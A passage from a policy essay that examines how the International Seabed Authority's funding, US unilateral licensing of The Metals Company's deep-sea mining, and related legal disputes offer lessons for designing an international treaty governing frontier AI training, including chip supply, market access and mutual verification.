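The $100 million from one average mine would cover more than seven times the Authority's present costs. Its staff would gain job security and its members could stop paying contributions, so both would have a reason to want the first mine approved. Cooper identifies another conflict of interest in draft rules for the Common Heritage Fund, which would have the Legal and Technical Commission both regulate contractors and advise on how to spend their royalties. He recommends strictly separating the two tasks.

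The payments to most countries are probably too small to influence their votes, but sponsoring states have much more at stake. Relying on governments for funding is also risky, because many members already pay late, and a regulator that cannot afford inspectors has to trust the companies.

If fixed fees paid for an AI body's reviews and inspections, the levy could go to a separate fund, which would have its own trustees and could not pay the regulator's salaries. Member governments would still know that each approval brought in money. Paying out an average of the previous five years' revenue would help, since one $25 million levy would then add only $5 million to the next year's payments.

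If permits were auctioned under a cap set in advance, approving a particular run would not change the proceeds, but members might be tempted to raise the cap when they needed money. The experts who assess danger should therefore set the cap, and neither they nor their employer should receive any of the proceeds.

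## Licensing outside the Authority: the United States and The Metals Company

A contractor frustrated with the Authority can go elsewhere only if a government outside the Convention will license it. The United States never joined the Convention, and since 1980 it has had its own law for licensing companies to mine the international seabed. The law was almost unused until President Trump revived it in 2025. The Metals Company then applied for American permission to mine. Its subsidiaries NORI and Tonga Offshore Mining hold contracts with the Authority and are now suing it.

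### The 1980 Act and the reciprocal arrangements

Congress passed the Deep Seabed Hard Mineral Resources Act two years before governments adopted the Convention (UNCLOS), and meant it to be temporary. One of the Act's purposes, quoted in the legal article *Are UNCLOS States Parties Ready to Meet their Obligation to Ensure*, was to encourage a treaty that would define the principle that deep seabed minerals are "the common heritage of mankind".

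The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), part of the Commerce Department, administers the Act. A company needs an exploration licence to survey a site and a commercial recovery permit to mine it. The Act disclaims any sovereignty over the seabed and regulates what Americans do there. A licence therefore excludes only other Americans and citizens of "reciprocating states", which are countries that have similar laws and respect American licences.

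Wang, writing in the *Breakthrough Journal* soon after Trump revived the Act, points out that it imposes substantial controls on mining. Applicants must prove that they have the money and technology, the government must assess the environmental effects in advance, and federal observers may sail on the ships. NOAA can also suspend work in an emergency. But NOAA's regulations date from the 1980s and lack detail, and Wang doubts that the agency could supervise an industry after deep cuts to its staff.

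Other industrial countries, including West Germany, Britain, France and Japan, soon passed similar laws. In 1982 West Germany, Britain and France agreed with the United States on how to resolve overlapping claims. Two years later these four governments, with Belgium, Italy, Japan and the Netherlands, signed a Provisional Understanding in which each promised not to license a site that another had already licensed. NOAA issued exploration licences to four groups of companies in 1984. In 1985 the commission preparing for the Authority declared such claims and agreements illegal. Metal prices were low, and nobody mined.

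The arrangements gave industrial states an alternative to Part XI, which probably strengthened their bargaining position in the negotiations that produced the 1994 Agreement. By 1998 the other seven governments had all joined the Convention. A company with an American licence can therefore expect much less recognition abroad than it could have in 1984.

### The applications since April 2025

Trump signed an executive order on 24 April 2025 to speed up American licensing on and beyond the US continental shelf. According to Earth Negotiations Bulletin, the order was meant to secure supplies of important minerals and reduce dependence on rival countries. The Metals Company's American subsidiary, TMC USA, applied within days for two areas of the Clarion-Clipperton Zone, now called USA-A and USA-B.

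| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| July 2025 | TMC USA amends its applications for exploration licences |
| 23 December 2025 | NOAA publishes both applications and invites comments |
| January 2026 | A new NOAA rule lets companies apply for a licence and a permit together, and TMC USA does so for USA-A |
| 28 April 2026 | NOAA finds the combined application fully compliant |
| 19 August 2026 | NOAA publishes it and allows 60 days for comments |
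| By 30 September 2026 | NOAA certifies the exploration application for USA-B, and two groups sue |
| 13 October 2026 | NOAA's scheduled date for an online hearing on USA-A |
| Mid-December 2026 | NOAA expects to decide whether to certify the USA-A application |

The January rule matters because the two stages used to come one after the other, so NOAA could see exploration results before it received a mining plan. The new procedure suits TMC USA particularly well because its sister companies have spent years exploring the same region under contracts with the Authority.

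The combined application covers about 65,000 square kilometres. Canadian Mining Journal's *TMC scores regulatory win in race to mine Pacific seafloor* describes this as an expanded area, while NOAA's *Deep Seabed Mining* (2026) states that it is the same area as in the earlier exploration application. The expansion seems to be in the area to be mined. In April 2025 the company asked to mine only about 25,000 square kilometres, and it now wants permission to mine the whole of USA-A.

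News reports often confuse the steps in NOAA's procedure:

1. *Full compliance* means that the application contains the required information.
2. *Certification* means that NOAA considers the applicant and its proposal eligible.
3. NOAA then completes its environmental review, proposes conditions and takes more comments.
4. Only after that can it issue a licence or permit.

On 9 November, Marine Technology News' *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month* (2026) carried a Reuters report that NOAA would decide on the licence and permit by mid-December. The company described a more limited step on its earnings call three days later. According to Hupp (2026), in *TMC the metals (NASDAQ:TMC) Announces Quarterly Earnings Results, Hits Expectations*, the December decision concerns certification, which would only begin the final environmental review and would not allow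 the company to start mining. Mathlouthi's statement that the United States has begun to license commercial mining is therefore premature.

The USA-B application is further along, but it covers only exploration. Ocean Mining Intel's *NOAA Certifies TMC USA’s USA B Exploration License Application* reports that the area covers about 122,000 square kilometres and holds 1.02 billion tonnes of nodules. The Center for Biological Diversity's *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit* (2026) announced a suit against a NOAA certification, evidently this one. The Center and the Conservation Council for Hawaiʻi accuse NOAA of withholding studies of the likely effects and information on whether the company qualifies. If they win, NOAA may have to repeat part of the procedure, but the suit does not challenge the United States' authority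 to license the international seabed.

Other companies have followed The Metals Company in applying to NOAA. A NOAA official said the agency had received more than ten applications by late January 2026. Deep Sea Minerals (2026), a Canadian company, announced on 4 December that NOAA had found its exploration application fully compliant, the first of the four steps.

Even with a permit, The Metals Company might still lack the money to start mining. The company and its partner Allseas have cut their estimate of the cost of reaching production from $800 million to $300 million, partly by planning to start at one million tonnes a year. In November, The Metals Company reported $123 million of available funds, less than half of the new estimate.

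In November the US government auctioned the first deep-sea mineral leases in its own waters, off American Samoa. *Trump Administration Awards First-Ever Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Leases* (Tomassoni, 2026) reports that a company bid $6 million for 31.5 million acres, or about 127,000 square kilometres. The sale went ahead although a judge had thrown out the federal fisheries agency's approval, as *Court ruling clouds US seabed auction in South Pacific* (The Northern Miner, 2026) reported that day. These leases may break American environmental law, but they do not challenge the Authority, which has no jurisdiction over minerals on a country's own continental shelf.

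### What binds a country outside the treaty

The United States told the Authority's Assembly in July 2026 that Part XI is a contract that binds only its parties. In its view, the older freedom of the high seas still applies to everyone else. Secretary-General Leticia Carvalho had warned in March 2025 that any unilateral mining "would constitute a violation of international law". In *The ISA's Proposed Advisory Opinion and the Obligations of State Parties*, Antsygina counts 39 member states, together with the African Group's 49, that have reaffirmed the Authority's sole jurisdiction. Some delegations regard common heritage as a peremptory norm, a rule so fundamental that no state can opt out of it.

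The legal dispute depends heavily on what "appropriation" means. Antsygina cites Kraska and Rewatkar, who argue that the American Act avoids appropriation because it claims neither sovereignty nor ownership of the seabed. Wolfrum similarly held that common heritage, so far as it is customary law, does not forbid a country from mining on its own. Nollkaemper and Dingwall read the ban much more broadly, as covering all exploration and mining outside the Authority. *UNCLOS Articles 137 and 139* denies that the ban in Article 137 has become customary law, because states that obey it may be following the treaty rather than a rule they think binds everyone.

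International law also exempts "persistent objectors", states that consistently opposed a rule while it was forming. This would only partly help the United States, because it once supported the ban on claiming sovereignty over the seabed.

The American argument that a permit does not amount to appropriation is weaker than the argument against any duty to apply to the Authority. A permit would let one company strip the nodules from a site, which other countries could reasonably see as little different from owning them. No court is likely to settle the question soon, because the United States has not accepted the jurisdiction of the Seabed Disputes Chamber.

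Mathlouthi (2026) avoids this dispute by separating pollution from ownership. Part XI deals with who may take the minerals, while Part XII of the Convention deals with protecting the sea. Mathlouthi argues that three duties in Part XII bind the United States as customary law, whatever the status of Part XI:

- to prevent pollution;
- to supervise companies with due diligence;
- to assess environmental effects before work begins.

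The evidence includes American practice and the 1958 Convention on the High Seas, to which the United States is a party. Mathlouthi accepts that Article 209(2) of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, which covers national laws on seabed pollution, does not bind non-parties such as the United States. But it can help show what due diligence requires.

This argument fits the physical problem well, because sediment drifts across the boundary of a licensed site, possibly into a site that another country sponsors. Mathlouthi also finds a gap in the 1972 London Convention on dumping at sea, which left out discharges from seabed mining on the assumption that a seabed regime would cover them. A country that licenses a mine on its own cannot share responsibility with the Authority or a sponsoring state.

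The practical effect would be limited. American law already requires an environmental assessment, so the dispute would be over whether NOAA's was good enough. Customary law sets no detailed limits on sediment or noise, and the Authority has not finished writing its own.

A country outside an AI treaty might likewise have a duty under customary law to assess dangerous training runs, as Uruguay had to assess its pulp mills.

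### Reserved areas and the advisory opinion

The American applications overlap 80,000 square kilometres of reserved areas, slightly more than NORI's whole contract area, and so threaten one of the few benefits that developing countries have already received. Neither side would accept that the other could lawfully exclude it, and two companies might end up with conflicting claims to the same nodules.

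In July 2026 Carvalho put to the Assembly a draft request for an advisory opinion from the Seabed Disputes Chamber. It contained three questions:

1. Has the ban on appropriation become customary international law?
2. What must members do to avoid recognising claims to the Area or its resources?
3. What must they do to avoid recognising rights over minerals already taken from it?

Antsygina considers the design clever because the Chamber can tell the Authority's members what their own duties are, even if it has no power to judge the United States. If those duties included refusing to insure, land or buy the nodules, American-licensed mining could become unprofitable without any ruling on whether it was legal.

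Many members liked the idea in principle but could not agree to send the request. Singapore complained that the draft had arrived too late. Argentina thought the questions might be too broad, while Antigua and Barbuda feared that too narrow an opinion could weaken the Authority. Australia said that members had not even discussed whether they needed an opinion. Russia supported the request. China supported it in principle but wanted to ask directly whether a non-party breaks international law by acting alone. Opus Oceani, an observer organisation, objected that the item isolated one country.

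The Assembly asked Malta to lead work on draft questions before its next session, in July 2027. That work will not produce recommendations or decide whether an opinion is necessary. The Council could request an opinion itself, as it did in the case of the 2011 opinion. The Assembly's caution is understandable, since an unfavourable answer on customary law would help the United States. But the second and third questions concern duties that members have already accepted, and members can pass laws while they debate the wording.

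### The ships and smelters of member states

The American applicants depend heavily on companies from countries that are party to the Convention. NOAA requires each applicant to show that it has the necessary technology or can reasonably expect to get it. American Deep Sea Minerals, founded in 2025, named four suitable ships in its application, flagged in the Bahamas, the Cook Islands and New Zealand. The Metals Company relies on Allseas, which has Swiss and Dutch connections, and on the Maltese-flagged ship Hidden Gem.

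Article 139 of the Convention requires members to ensure that their nationals, and anyone their nationals effectively control, follow Part XI. *Are UNCLOS States Parties Ready to Meet their Obligation to Ensure* argues that Canada must therefore ensure that The Metals Company's American subsidiary complies, and that states whose companies supply ships, engineering or finance may have similar duties. The paper also finds that most members have not begun to put the obligation into national law.

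Antsygina is more doubtful. The Convention gives a sponsoring state a clear way to control its contractor, but gives none to a country like Canada, which has sponsored nobody in this case. Company law also generally treats a subsidiary as separate from its parent, so Canada might have to change that law to reach an American company. Even on the broad reading, Canada would only have to take reasonable steps, not guarantee the result. It could probably meet that standard by forbidding the Canadian parent to finance or direct the work, without claiming any power over the subsidiary.

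Japan may provide the first real test. The Metals Company is considering using a plant owned by the Japanese company PAMCO to process its first nodules if its planned American plant is not ready. Japan's government plans to pay up to half the cost of adapting the PAMCO plant. The Chamber's 2011 opinion excluded processing on land from "activities in the Area", so Article 139 might not apply. But the separate duty not to recognise rights over the minerals might, since a smelter that accepts the nodules treats the company as entitled to them. If Japan, one of the Authority's leading members, helps pay for that work, other governments will find it hard to refuse their own companies.

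### Too slow, or bound to lose the United States

Wang blames the Authority. Its mining rules need consensus, so opponents could delay them indefinitely, and a company or country that wanted to mine would eventually look elsewhere. On this account, a system for managing a shared resource will not survive unless it offers a realistic way to use that resource. The Metals Company's history fits, since the company turned to Washington nearly four years after Nauru triggered the two-year deadline. The United States has also complained about the delay, and in July called for the "timely completion" of workable rules.

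*Are UNCLOS States Parties Ready to Meet their Obligation to Ensure* rejects this explanation, arguing that more drafting by the Authority would not have changed the US position. The United States originally objected to the terms of Part XI, not the pace of the Authority's work, and stayed out even after the 1994 Agreement. The executive order aimed to reduce dependence on rivals such as China, which a finished international code would not have done. In July 2026 the Authority's Assembly elected Italy to a Council seat on the understanding that Italy would give it up if the United States joined.

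The two explanations account for different facts. Delay largely explains why The Metals Company left, though Wang notes that the timing was odd, since a new Secretary-General had taken office promising progress only months earlier. Delay does not explain why the United States had a rival licence to offer. It also does not explain the applications from the other three companies whose exploration applications were public by mid-2026 (American Metal Resources, SeaX and American Deep Sea Minerals), since none of them held a contract with the Authority.

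If the Authority had finished its mining code in 2020, The Metals Company might well have stayed in the system, and the American route would have looked much less credible without an experienced applicant. The United States would probably still have revived its law. The Authority could have limited the damage by working faster, but it could not have prevented a powerful non-member from licensing its own companies.

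Wang proposes finishing the code quickly to give companies a reason to stay. But if members lowered their standards to finish it sooner, any company could then win concessions by threatening to leave. Members also need to penalize companies that leave, and they have the means to do so.

### The United States, China and an AI treaty

A country outside an AI treaty would not need to issue a rival licence for its developers to train models. The Metals Company needs a government to back its title to the metal, but an AI developer could begin training if its own government did not require permission.

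Unlicensed training would also harm members more than unlicensed mining would. An American mine would take nodules from particular sites and perhaps lower metal prices, but the Authority could still regulate everyone else. An unlicensed training run could produce a model that endangered members as much as the country that allowed it. Members' developers would also lose customers to a less restricted rival and press their governments to leave too.

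Most frontier AI development happens in the United States and China, so the treaty needs both. If China stayed out, the other members could restrict its chip supply, which might slow it down. If the United States stayed out, the remaining members would have little power over it, because many of them rely on its cloud services, AI models and military protection. Neither government is likely to accept strict limits for long while the other trains freely.

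| Incentive | How it could work for AI | What the seabed regime had |
|---|---|---|
| Chip supply | Exporters sell advanced chips only to members in good standing | No agreement to withhold ships or mining equipment |
| Market access | Members exclude unlicensed models | A duty not to recognise claims to minerals, with no agreed trade rules |
| Mutual verification | Rivals inspect each other's large data centres | Inspection of the Authority's own contractors only |
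| Refusal to deal | Members forbid their companies to serve unlicensed developers | A general duty that most members have not put into law |

The seabed regime therefore had neither a controlled supply of equipment nor a system for rivals to verify each other. It had the beginnings of the other two incentives, but members never turned them into working rules.

*Chip supply* would be most useful as an incentive to stay for countries that cannot make advanced chips. It would have less effect on the United States, whose companies design most of these chips, although the factories and manufacturing machines are largely in allied countries. China already faces American export controls, so its incentive would have to be a promise of more chips, and the United States would worry about strengthening a competitor that might later withdraw. Exporters could reduce that risk by releasing chips in instalments,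 each after a successful inspection. The offer will lose value, however, as China's own chip industry improves.

Denying market access should work better for AI models than for metals. Once a refinery has mixed cobalt from several sources, a buyer can hardly tell which part came from an unlicensed mine. A frontier model usually reaches customers through a known company's online service, which a regulator can block or fine. Some customers would get around the block, and it wouldn't stop people from using published weights. But a developer with large foreign sales would have a strong reason to want its home government in the treaty. Members should agree on the ban in advance, since each would otherwise be tempted to keep buying the best model while others gave it up.

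Under a *refusal to deal* rule, members would forbid their companies to sell chips, rent computing power, lend money or provide insurance to an unlicensed developer anywhere. Experience with Article 139 suggests that the treaty should list the forbidden services, explicitly cover parent companies and their foreign subsidiaries, and require each state to pass the necessary law before it can join. The main difficulty is retaliation. The United States has already told the Authority's Assembly that it is concerned about measures that block companies licensed under national systems. A small country could not withstand American pressure alone, so the largest members would have to act together.

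Mutual verification is the incentive most likely to bring in both the United States and China, because neither can get it by staying out. If American officials fear that China is preparing a dangerous training run, and Chinese officials fear the same of the United States, each may accept limits in return for good evidence that the other is keeping to them. The United States would have gained no comparable security from restraint on seabed mining. This incentive is much weaker if either government thinks it is comfortably ahead or that its rival could hide a large run. An agreement would also have to cover military projects, which both governments would be reluctant to open to inspectors.

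The conditions for an AI treaty to take effect could help. The Convention came into force once 60 states had ratified it, and none of them had to be capable of mining. An AI treaty's limits on training should take effect only when both the United States and China have joined. This gives each of them a veto, which is a danger because the nuclear test ban treaty of 1996 needs ratification by 44 named states and has still not come into force. Requiring only two ratifications would be safer, and other countries could prepare their laws and inspectors while they waited.

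The two governments could also start with a smaller agreement, as the eight industrial states did in 1984. They might notify each other of very large runs, allow visits to a few data centres and agree on which test results should stop training. Other countries could join later, and the founders would promise to renegotiate the rules within a fixed time. Without that promise, the founders might prefer their private arrangement to a treaty with everyone else.

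A member can withdraw from the Convention on a year's notice. An AI treaty should also require at least a year, with licences and inspections continuing throughout. Three months' notice would be shorter than the 104-day run in the earlier example. A year would give the other members time to restrict chip sales and try to negotiate before the departing country could lawfully start an unlicensed run. It would not stop a government prepared to break the treaty, so exporters should not supply years' worth of chips in advance.
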